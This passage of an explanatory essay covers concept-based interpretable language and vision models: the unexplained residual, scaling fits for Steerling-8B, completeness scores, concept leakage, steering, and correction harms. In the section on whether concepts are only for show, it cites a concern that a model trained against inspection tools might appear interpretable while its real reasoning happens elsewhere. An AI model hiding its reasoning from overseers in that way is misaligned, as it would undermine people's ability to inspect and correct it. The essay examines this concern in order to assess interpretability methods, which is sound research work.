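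Steerling-8B's actual concept share was 87.6%, about 4 points below the forecast. The residual was therefore 12.4% instead of 8.5%, almost 1.5 times as large as forecast. The forecast extended the curve to about 250 times the compute of the largest small-scale runs. The small models also had 30% dropout on the residual from the start, while Steerling-8B had only 10% for most of its training.

A second fit gives a less optimistic answer. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The second fit therefore treats the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D separately:

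*m(P, D) = e − A_P·P^(−α) − A_D·D^(−β)*

For the diffusion models, this accounts for 88% of the variation in concept share, compared with 50% for compute alone. Its ceiling is only 86.4%, which would leave a permanent residual of almost 14%. The ceiling for autoregressive models is 90.3%. Steerling-8B's concept share of 87.6% is already above the ceiling for diffusion models, though within the 90% interval, which extends to 88.2%. The instruction-tuned version, at 89.3%, is above the whole interval. It was trained differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but 86.4% clearly isn't a hard limit.

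Every model in these fits had the same library of known concepts, the same number of discovered concepts and the same 256 base vectors. The curves therefore show the effect of more training with a fixed set of concepts. We can't determine from them whether adding concepts would shrink the residual, or at what point adding more would stop helping.

### Are the concepts only for show?

In *simulus shortform*, LessWrong commenter simulus objects that training a model to have readable concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The commenter calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the tools people use to inspect it. Such training can teach the model to pass inspection while its real reasoning happens elsewhere.

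This objection has some force because the residual normally compensates for any error in the concepts, so good performance is little evidence that the concepts are right. The removal test partly answers the objection. If benchmark scores barely change without the residual, the known and discovered concepts together must carry most of the information that those benchmarks need.

Showing that the concepts match their names is harder. During much of pretraining, Guide Labs sometimes replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones, partly to prevent leakage. In the smaller model, phasing this out completely left benchmark performance unchanged, but the score for how well concept names matched their top tokens stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the replacement continued half the time. The names can therefore become much less accurate without lowering benchmark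 performance.

Guide Labs' main evidence that the concepts have an effect comes from steering, which means strengthening or weakening a concept while the model writes. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested 100 concepts on 20 prompts each. A language model rated how strongly each text expressed the chosen concept and how well written it was. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

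A later test used 72 concepts and compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. Both ratings run from 0 to 2, and the combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
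| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced much worse text. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active however strongly Guide Labs steered, which it associates with rarer concepts. Mid-training then included short phases that taught the model to respond to steering, and the results improved.

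These experiments show that the concept vectors can influence the text, but not that the model normally uses those concepts to make its predictions. In the later test, Guide Labs added the concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers, before the split into three parts, so the change could reach the output through the discovered part or the residual as well as through the named concept. The special training phases make the mid-training result even less informative about what the model does without steering.

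Deleting a concept's contribution while keeping everything else fixed would be a more direct test. Nguyen demonstrates this with a concept for tenancy law, on a prompt about a landlord who won't return a deposit, but the measured results cover only strengthening concepts. Testing the names would require checking whether deleting a concept changes the passages its name describes and leaves others unchanged.

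Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports a larger effect from weakening concepts. On prompts asking for harmful content, suppressing the responsible concepts and copying in the concept pattern of a refusal reduced harmful responses from 80% to 29%. A model that refused every request would score 0%, so the result needs a comparison on harmless prompts. It is also unclear why 29% of the responses were still harmful. The relevant information might have passed through the residual or through concepts that were not suppressed.

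## Does part of the model stay unexplained however many concepts are named?

Some of the model usually stays unexplained. The fitted ceilings for Steerling-8B don't show whether its residual would eventually vanish, and most of the image models didn't match the linear probe's performance. Whatever remains could be information that no concept in the candidate bank describes, many small effects that aren't worth naming individually, or combinations of concepts that a linear layer can't express. These would need different remedies, and none of them shows that part of a model can't be explained.

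### A score for completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, asked how much of a trained network's accuracy a set of concepts can recover:

*completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (network's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)*

The best accuracy is estimated by training a small neural network to turn the concept scores back into the original network's features, from which the original network finishes the computation.

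They tested this on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Four discovered concepts had a completeness of 0.97. The network was 90% accurate and guessing gives 50%, so predictions made from the concepts were about 88.8% accurate.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because each concept gets a separate score for every ten-word stretch of a review, so the small network receives far more than four numbers. The concepts are also directions in the features, and some have no obvious name. The most typical passages for one concept often contain "not", "too" and "even", which Yeh and colleagues interpret as a less direct kind of negativity. They warn that if completeness is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be using something hard to explain.

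Like the accuracy loss described earlier, the score can fail to reflect changed answers. Here the network and the concept version could agree on as few as about 79% of the reviews, if they make their mistakes on different ones, or as many as 99%.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, measure how well concepts recover the network's outputs instead. They prove that

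*smallest error in the outputs ≤ L × error in reconstructing the features*

where L is the most that the rest of the network can amplify a change in the features. Concepts that reconstruct the features perfectly therefore leave nothing out. But this doesn't show that the concepts mean anything to people, as Kůr and colleagues acknowledge. One earlier method that they discuss reconstructs the features perfectly by counting the leftover directions as one more concept.

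### Information with no word

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that automatic discovery can't make every concept bank complete. Discovery needs both concepts that people can put into words and a general-purpose model that can recognise them, and specialised fields may have neither. The paper adds that models built with automatic discovery still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks.

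That accuracy gap is only weak evidence that some of what the model uses can't be named, because poor scoring or too few concepts would also produce a gap. On the bird photographs, Gong and colleagues closed almost all of the gap that Res-CBM had left by changing both the concepts and the scoring. Unless leakage explains their result, most of what Res-CBM left out could be put into words.

An everyday word that is missing from the candidate bank can easily be added, and people can coin a word for a pattern they see but can't name. A pattern that people can't perceive is harder to deal with. *Measuring What Matters* gives an artificial example in which a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types. At some image resolutions, a machine can detect a robot's mouth type but a person can't. The concept can still be named "mouth type", but nobody could check the model's score for it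 by looking at the picture.

Not every task has a part that can't be put into words. When a task depends on a few visible things, concept discovery can find all of them. Yeh and colleagues made images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels. They showed people image patches typical of each discovered concept and asked which shape the patches had in common. Everyone who saw the concepts from their method identified all five relevant shapes. People who saw concepts from the other methods identified an average of between 2.8 and 3.9.

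### Many directions that each matter a little

Suppose the first concept closes half of an accuracy gap, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and the k-th closes 1 ÷ (k(k + 1)) of it. The share of the gap left after k concepts is then 1 ÷ (k + 1), which is 10% after 9 concepts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. Every part of the gap corresponds to a concept that can be named, but each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many concepts, and few people would read a thousand concepts to understand one answer.

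Kůr and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that real remainders are spread out in this way. They compressed the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, an image classifier, into 5, 25 or 50 unnamed concepts using five methods. They then divided the leftover error's effect on the outputs by the largest effect an error of that size could have. For the features just before the last layer, this ratio averaged 0.269 with 5 concepts and 0.260 with 50. They conclude that the error is spread over many directions instead of concentrated in those that affect the outputs most.

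However, an error confined to a few moderately important directions could produce a similar ratio. Fifty concepts are very few for 2,048 features, so the experiment doesn't show what would remain unexplained with a large concept bank.

For a fixed set of features, this kind of remainder eventually disappears, since enough independent concepts can reproduce any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are named. The obstacle is the length of the concept bank. *ReCBM* (2026) searches for a small set of concepts for each class so that a person has less to read. It favours concepts that strongly affect the prediction and that the other concepts can't reconstruct. The set is large enough when a learned module can use it to fill in the remaining concepts without making the concepts or the prediction less accurate. The reader has fewer concepts to check but must trust the module, and the search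 can't find concepts missing from the original bank.

### Combinations that a linear layer can't express

A remainder can persist even if the bank contains every relevant concept. The simplest case is exclusive-or, the earlier example from Debot and Marra, where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. Suppose a staircase lamp is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, and a model has to tell from a photograph of the switches whether the lamp is on. Its concepts are "left switch up" and "right switch up", each scored 1 or 0.

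| Left up | Right up | Lamp | Left + right | Left + right − 2 × both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | on | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | on | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | off | 2 | 0 |

As with adding digits, a linear layer can't get every case right. Whatever its weights, its scores for the two "on" rows have the same total as its scores for the two "off" rows. If both "on" scores are positive, at least one "off" score must be positive too, so the layer can get at most three of the four rows right.

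A model whose residual has one neuron for each "on" row can always be right. If the four rows are equally common, concept-only mode can agree with this model on at most 75% of inputs. Agreement falls to 50% if the model puts no weight on the concepts themselves, because its answer never changes once the residual is held constant.

As in the knee example, either a richer predictor or a compound concept can replace the residual. Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability that help compare the drawbacks of these options. A prediction has *representation interpretability* if it uses only inputs that people understand, and *functional interpretability* if people can follow how the model combines its inputs. The linear layer with a residual has only functional interpretability, while a neural network whose only inputs are the two switches has only representation interpretability.

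A predictor made of rules can have both. Here it needs two rules, "left up and right down" and "right up and left down". Adding two handwritten digits is also manageable, since even the most common sum, 9, comes from only ten pairs of digits. But the number of rules can grow quickly. Yeh and colleagues extend exclusive-or to m concepts, where the answer is "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Changing any one concept changes the answer, so every rule has to mention all m. Each of the 2^(m−1) combinations with an odd number present therefore needs its own rule, which makes 512 rules for ten concepts.

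The other solution is to add the compound concept "both switches up". A linear layer then gives the right answer, as the last column of the table shows, but its weights are harder to interpret. "Left switch up" has a weight of +1, which suggests that raising the left switch turns the lamp on, but it does so only when the right switch is down.

Corrections also become riskier. If both switches are up but the model detects only the right one, it scores 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 and wrongly outputs "on". A user who corrects "left switch up" but overlooks the compound concept raises the score to 2, and the output is still wrong. The model could avoid this by computing the compound concept from its parts. A discovery method would still have to find the right compounds, and the 112 bird concepts alone form 6,216 pairs.

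Many classification tasks don't have this problem. If each class has its own fixed set of concepts, a linear layer can score a class by adding 1 for each concept present that is in its set, subtracting 1 for each concept present that isn't, and then subtracting the number of concepts in the set. The score is minus the number of mismatches, so the right class gets 0 and every other class gets a negative score. A linear classifier can therefore identify every bird species from the majority-vote labels. Exclusive-or is difficult because "on" covers two opposite settings of the switches.

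One can test whether interactions cause a remainder by fitting a neural network to the same concept scores and measuring how much the error falls. Kůr and colleagues did this for the concepts they extracted from ResNet-50, and the best predictors they fit reduced the error by at most about 9%. The concepts therefore seem to have lacked most of the missing information. However, their test was unlikely to reveal strong interactions, because the outputs they tried to recover are a linear function of the features.

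Unreliable concept scores can leave a similar gap. *Measuring What Matters* includes a task in which a model checks whether a Sudoku board is valid. The 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a linear layer only has to check that all 27 are present. If each concept score is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the model rejects about 24% of valid boards. A residual that judges the whole board could help, even though the 27 concepts fully determine whether a board is valid and a linear layer can combine them. More accurate concept scores would fix this problem, but adding concepts wouldn't.

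### What agreement does and doesn't limit

Suppose a medical model's concept-only mode agrees with the full model on 88% of 1,000 test patients. For the other 120, the concepts alone lead to a different decision from the full model's, so a doctor who reads only the concepts gets an explanation of a decision the model didn't make.

The concepts may not fully explain the other 880 decisions either, because agreement scores have the weaknesses described earlier. It is therefore safer to treat s as an upper limit on the share of decisions that the concepts explain.

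This limit applies to one trained model with one concept bank. In the switch example, a linear layer can't get past 75%, but two rules reach 100% with the same concepts. Training the model with a penalty on its residual could also raise s without any new concepts.

The completeness score sets a broader limit because it allows any predictor that uses the concept scores, and it would be 1 for the two switches. But it applies to only one concept bank. In practice, researchers estimate it by training one network, so a low value may only mean that the training went badly.

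If anything can count as a concept, some concept bank will match the model 100% of the time. One could simply add a concept called "the model's answer", which would always agree with the model and explain nothing. Whether part of the model stays unexplained however many concepts are added therefore depends partly on which concepts people accept as explanations.

### Should the residual be as small as possible?

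Debot and Marra consider a residual uninterpretable by definition, because nothing in training ties it to a human meaning, and if something did, the residual would be a concept. They therefore want models to rely on it as little as possible, and they let the user decide how much accuracy to give up in exchange.

They hold this view even when the residual looks readable. In one of their examples, all five concepts are present and the side channel supplies the rule "answer yes if all five are present". The rule is easy to follow, but a neural network selected it, and the user can't tell why it didn't select one that checks only the first concept or one that always answers yes. Parisini and colleagues make a related case against leakage, which is unintended information in the concept scores. They see concept models as promising for high-risk uses and offer guidelines for preventing leakage.

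*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* takes the opposite position. It argues that a useful model must get some information from outside its concepts, because concept banks are usually incomplete and people rarely accept a large loss of accuracy in return for interpretability. The paper also says many claims that leakage makes a model uninterpretable can't be tested, because they don't define interpretability. It proposes judging models by measurable properties, such as whether correcting their concepts improves their answers.

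The paper calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. For a model with a separate residual, they are approximately:

*sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)*

*localization: I(Y;ĉ|R, other scores) ≈ I(Y;c|other concepts)*

Y is the answer, X the input, R the residual, C the true concepts, and ĉ the model's score for a single concept c. Sufficiency means the residual contains everything relevant that the concepts leave out. Localization means each concept's own information stays in its score.

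The earlier model tells sparrows, gulls, cats and dogs apart, with "wings" as its only concept. If "wings" separates birds from mammals and the residual records only which of the two birds or two mammals the animal is, the model meets both conditions. If the residual records the species itself, sufficiency still holds but localization fails, because the "wings" score adds nothing to what the residual already contains.

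To encourage benign leakage, the paper trains models with the loss described earlier, which penalises wrong answers given after all the concepts have been corrected. With an ideal predictor, the lowest value this loss can reach is

*H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)*

The concept bank alone determines the first term, so training can lower the loss only by putting more of the missing information into the residual. Debot and Marra's penalty instead discourages the model from using that information. The two approaches conflict less as the bank improves, because a complete bank is sufficient without the residual.

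The loss doesn't directly enforce localization, but the paper hypothesizes that localization arises anyway, because using a given concept value is simpler for a network than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

An experiment in the paper with an ordinary network supports this. It replaced the values of 22 neurons near the output with the true bird concepts in the correction loss, but never trained the neurons to predict those concepts. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons came to track the concepts fairly well, with an average ROC-AUC of 81% (guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%).

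The main evidence is the earlier bird model with a residual of 500 numbers. It gave its largest weights to much the same concepts as a low-leakage model and detected the concepts almost as well, with an ROC-AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%. The loss also made models with separate residuals respond to corrections on four further datasets. Models that store the extra information in the concept scores did worse, because correcting a score overwrites that information. On the animals with nine concepts, the accuracy of these models fell at first as more concepts were corrected.

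The paper's claim that a low-leakage model's concepts also explain its predictions only partially is less convincing. If a model has no leakage, its concepts fully determine its answers, including the wrong ones, so they explain its decisions even where they don't account for the right answer.

### Why responding to corrections is not enough

A model can respond well to corrections and still rely heavily on its residual, as the plain bird model of Zabounidis and colleagues does. Suppose the "wings" score in the four-animal model is wrong on 20% of images, while the residual always correctly records which of the two birds or two mammals the animal is. The model is 80% accurate, and correcting "wings" raises this to 100%. But holding the residual constant limits the model to two answers, one bird and one mammal, so it agrees with its normal answers only 50% of the time.

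This model is mostly adequate for someone who wants to correct its mistakes, but it doesn't explain why it answered "sparrow" and not "gull."

Debot and Marra make the same objection in general terms. They add that how a model responds to corrections also depends on its design and on whether the corrected values resemble those it was trained on.

Marcou and colleagues found that their residual model was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a linear classifier when both were given the true values of all 22 bird concepts. The residual must therefore have supplied the right answer on at least about 5% of the images, even though the model responds strongly to corrections.

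Correcting a concept can still do harm when leakage is benign. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which shares an author with the defence of leakage, proves that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. Harm here is measured by squared error, which has no upper limit, and the proof shows only that such cases exist.

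The residual can learn to compensate for the concept detector's errors. Suppose knee severity is 3a, where a is +1 if bone spurs are present and −1 if they are absent. If the detector misses some spurs, the concept part predicts −3 for those patients instead of +3, and the residual may learn to add the missing 6. When a doctor corrects the concept, the concept part rises to +3, but the residual still adds 6, so the prediction becomes 9 instead of 3.

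The loss that encourages benign leakage covers only the case where every concept is correct, but a doctor will usually check just a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* found that this loss reduced the harm from correcting every concept but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only some. It proposes a further loss that penalises any increase in error as more concepts are corrected. Training with both losses made harm from partial corrections much rarer and milder, without lowering accuracy. The paper also found more harm when concept labels were incomplete, so corrections may be least reliable where the case for leakage is strongest.
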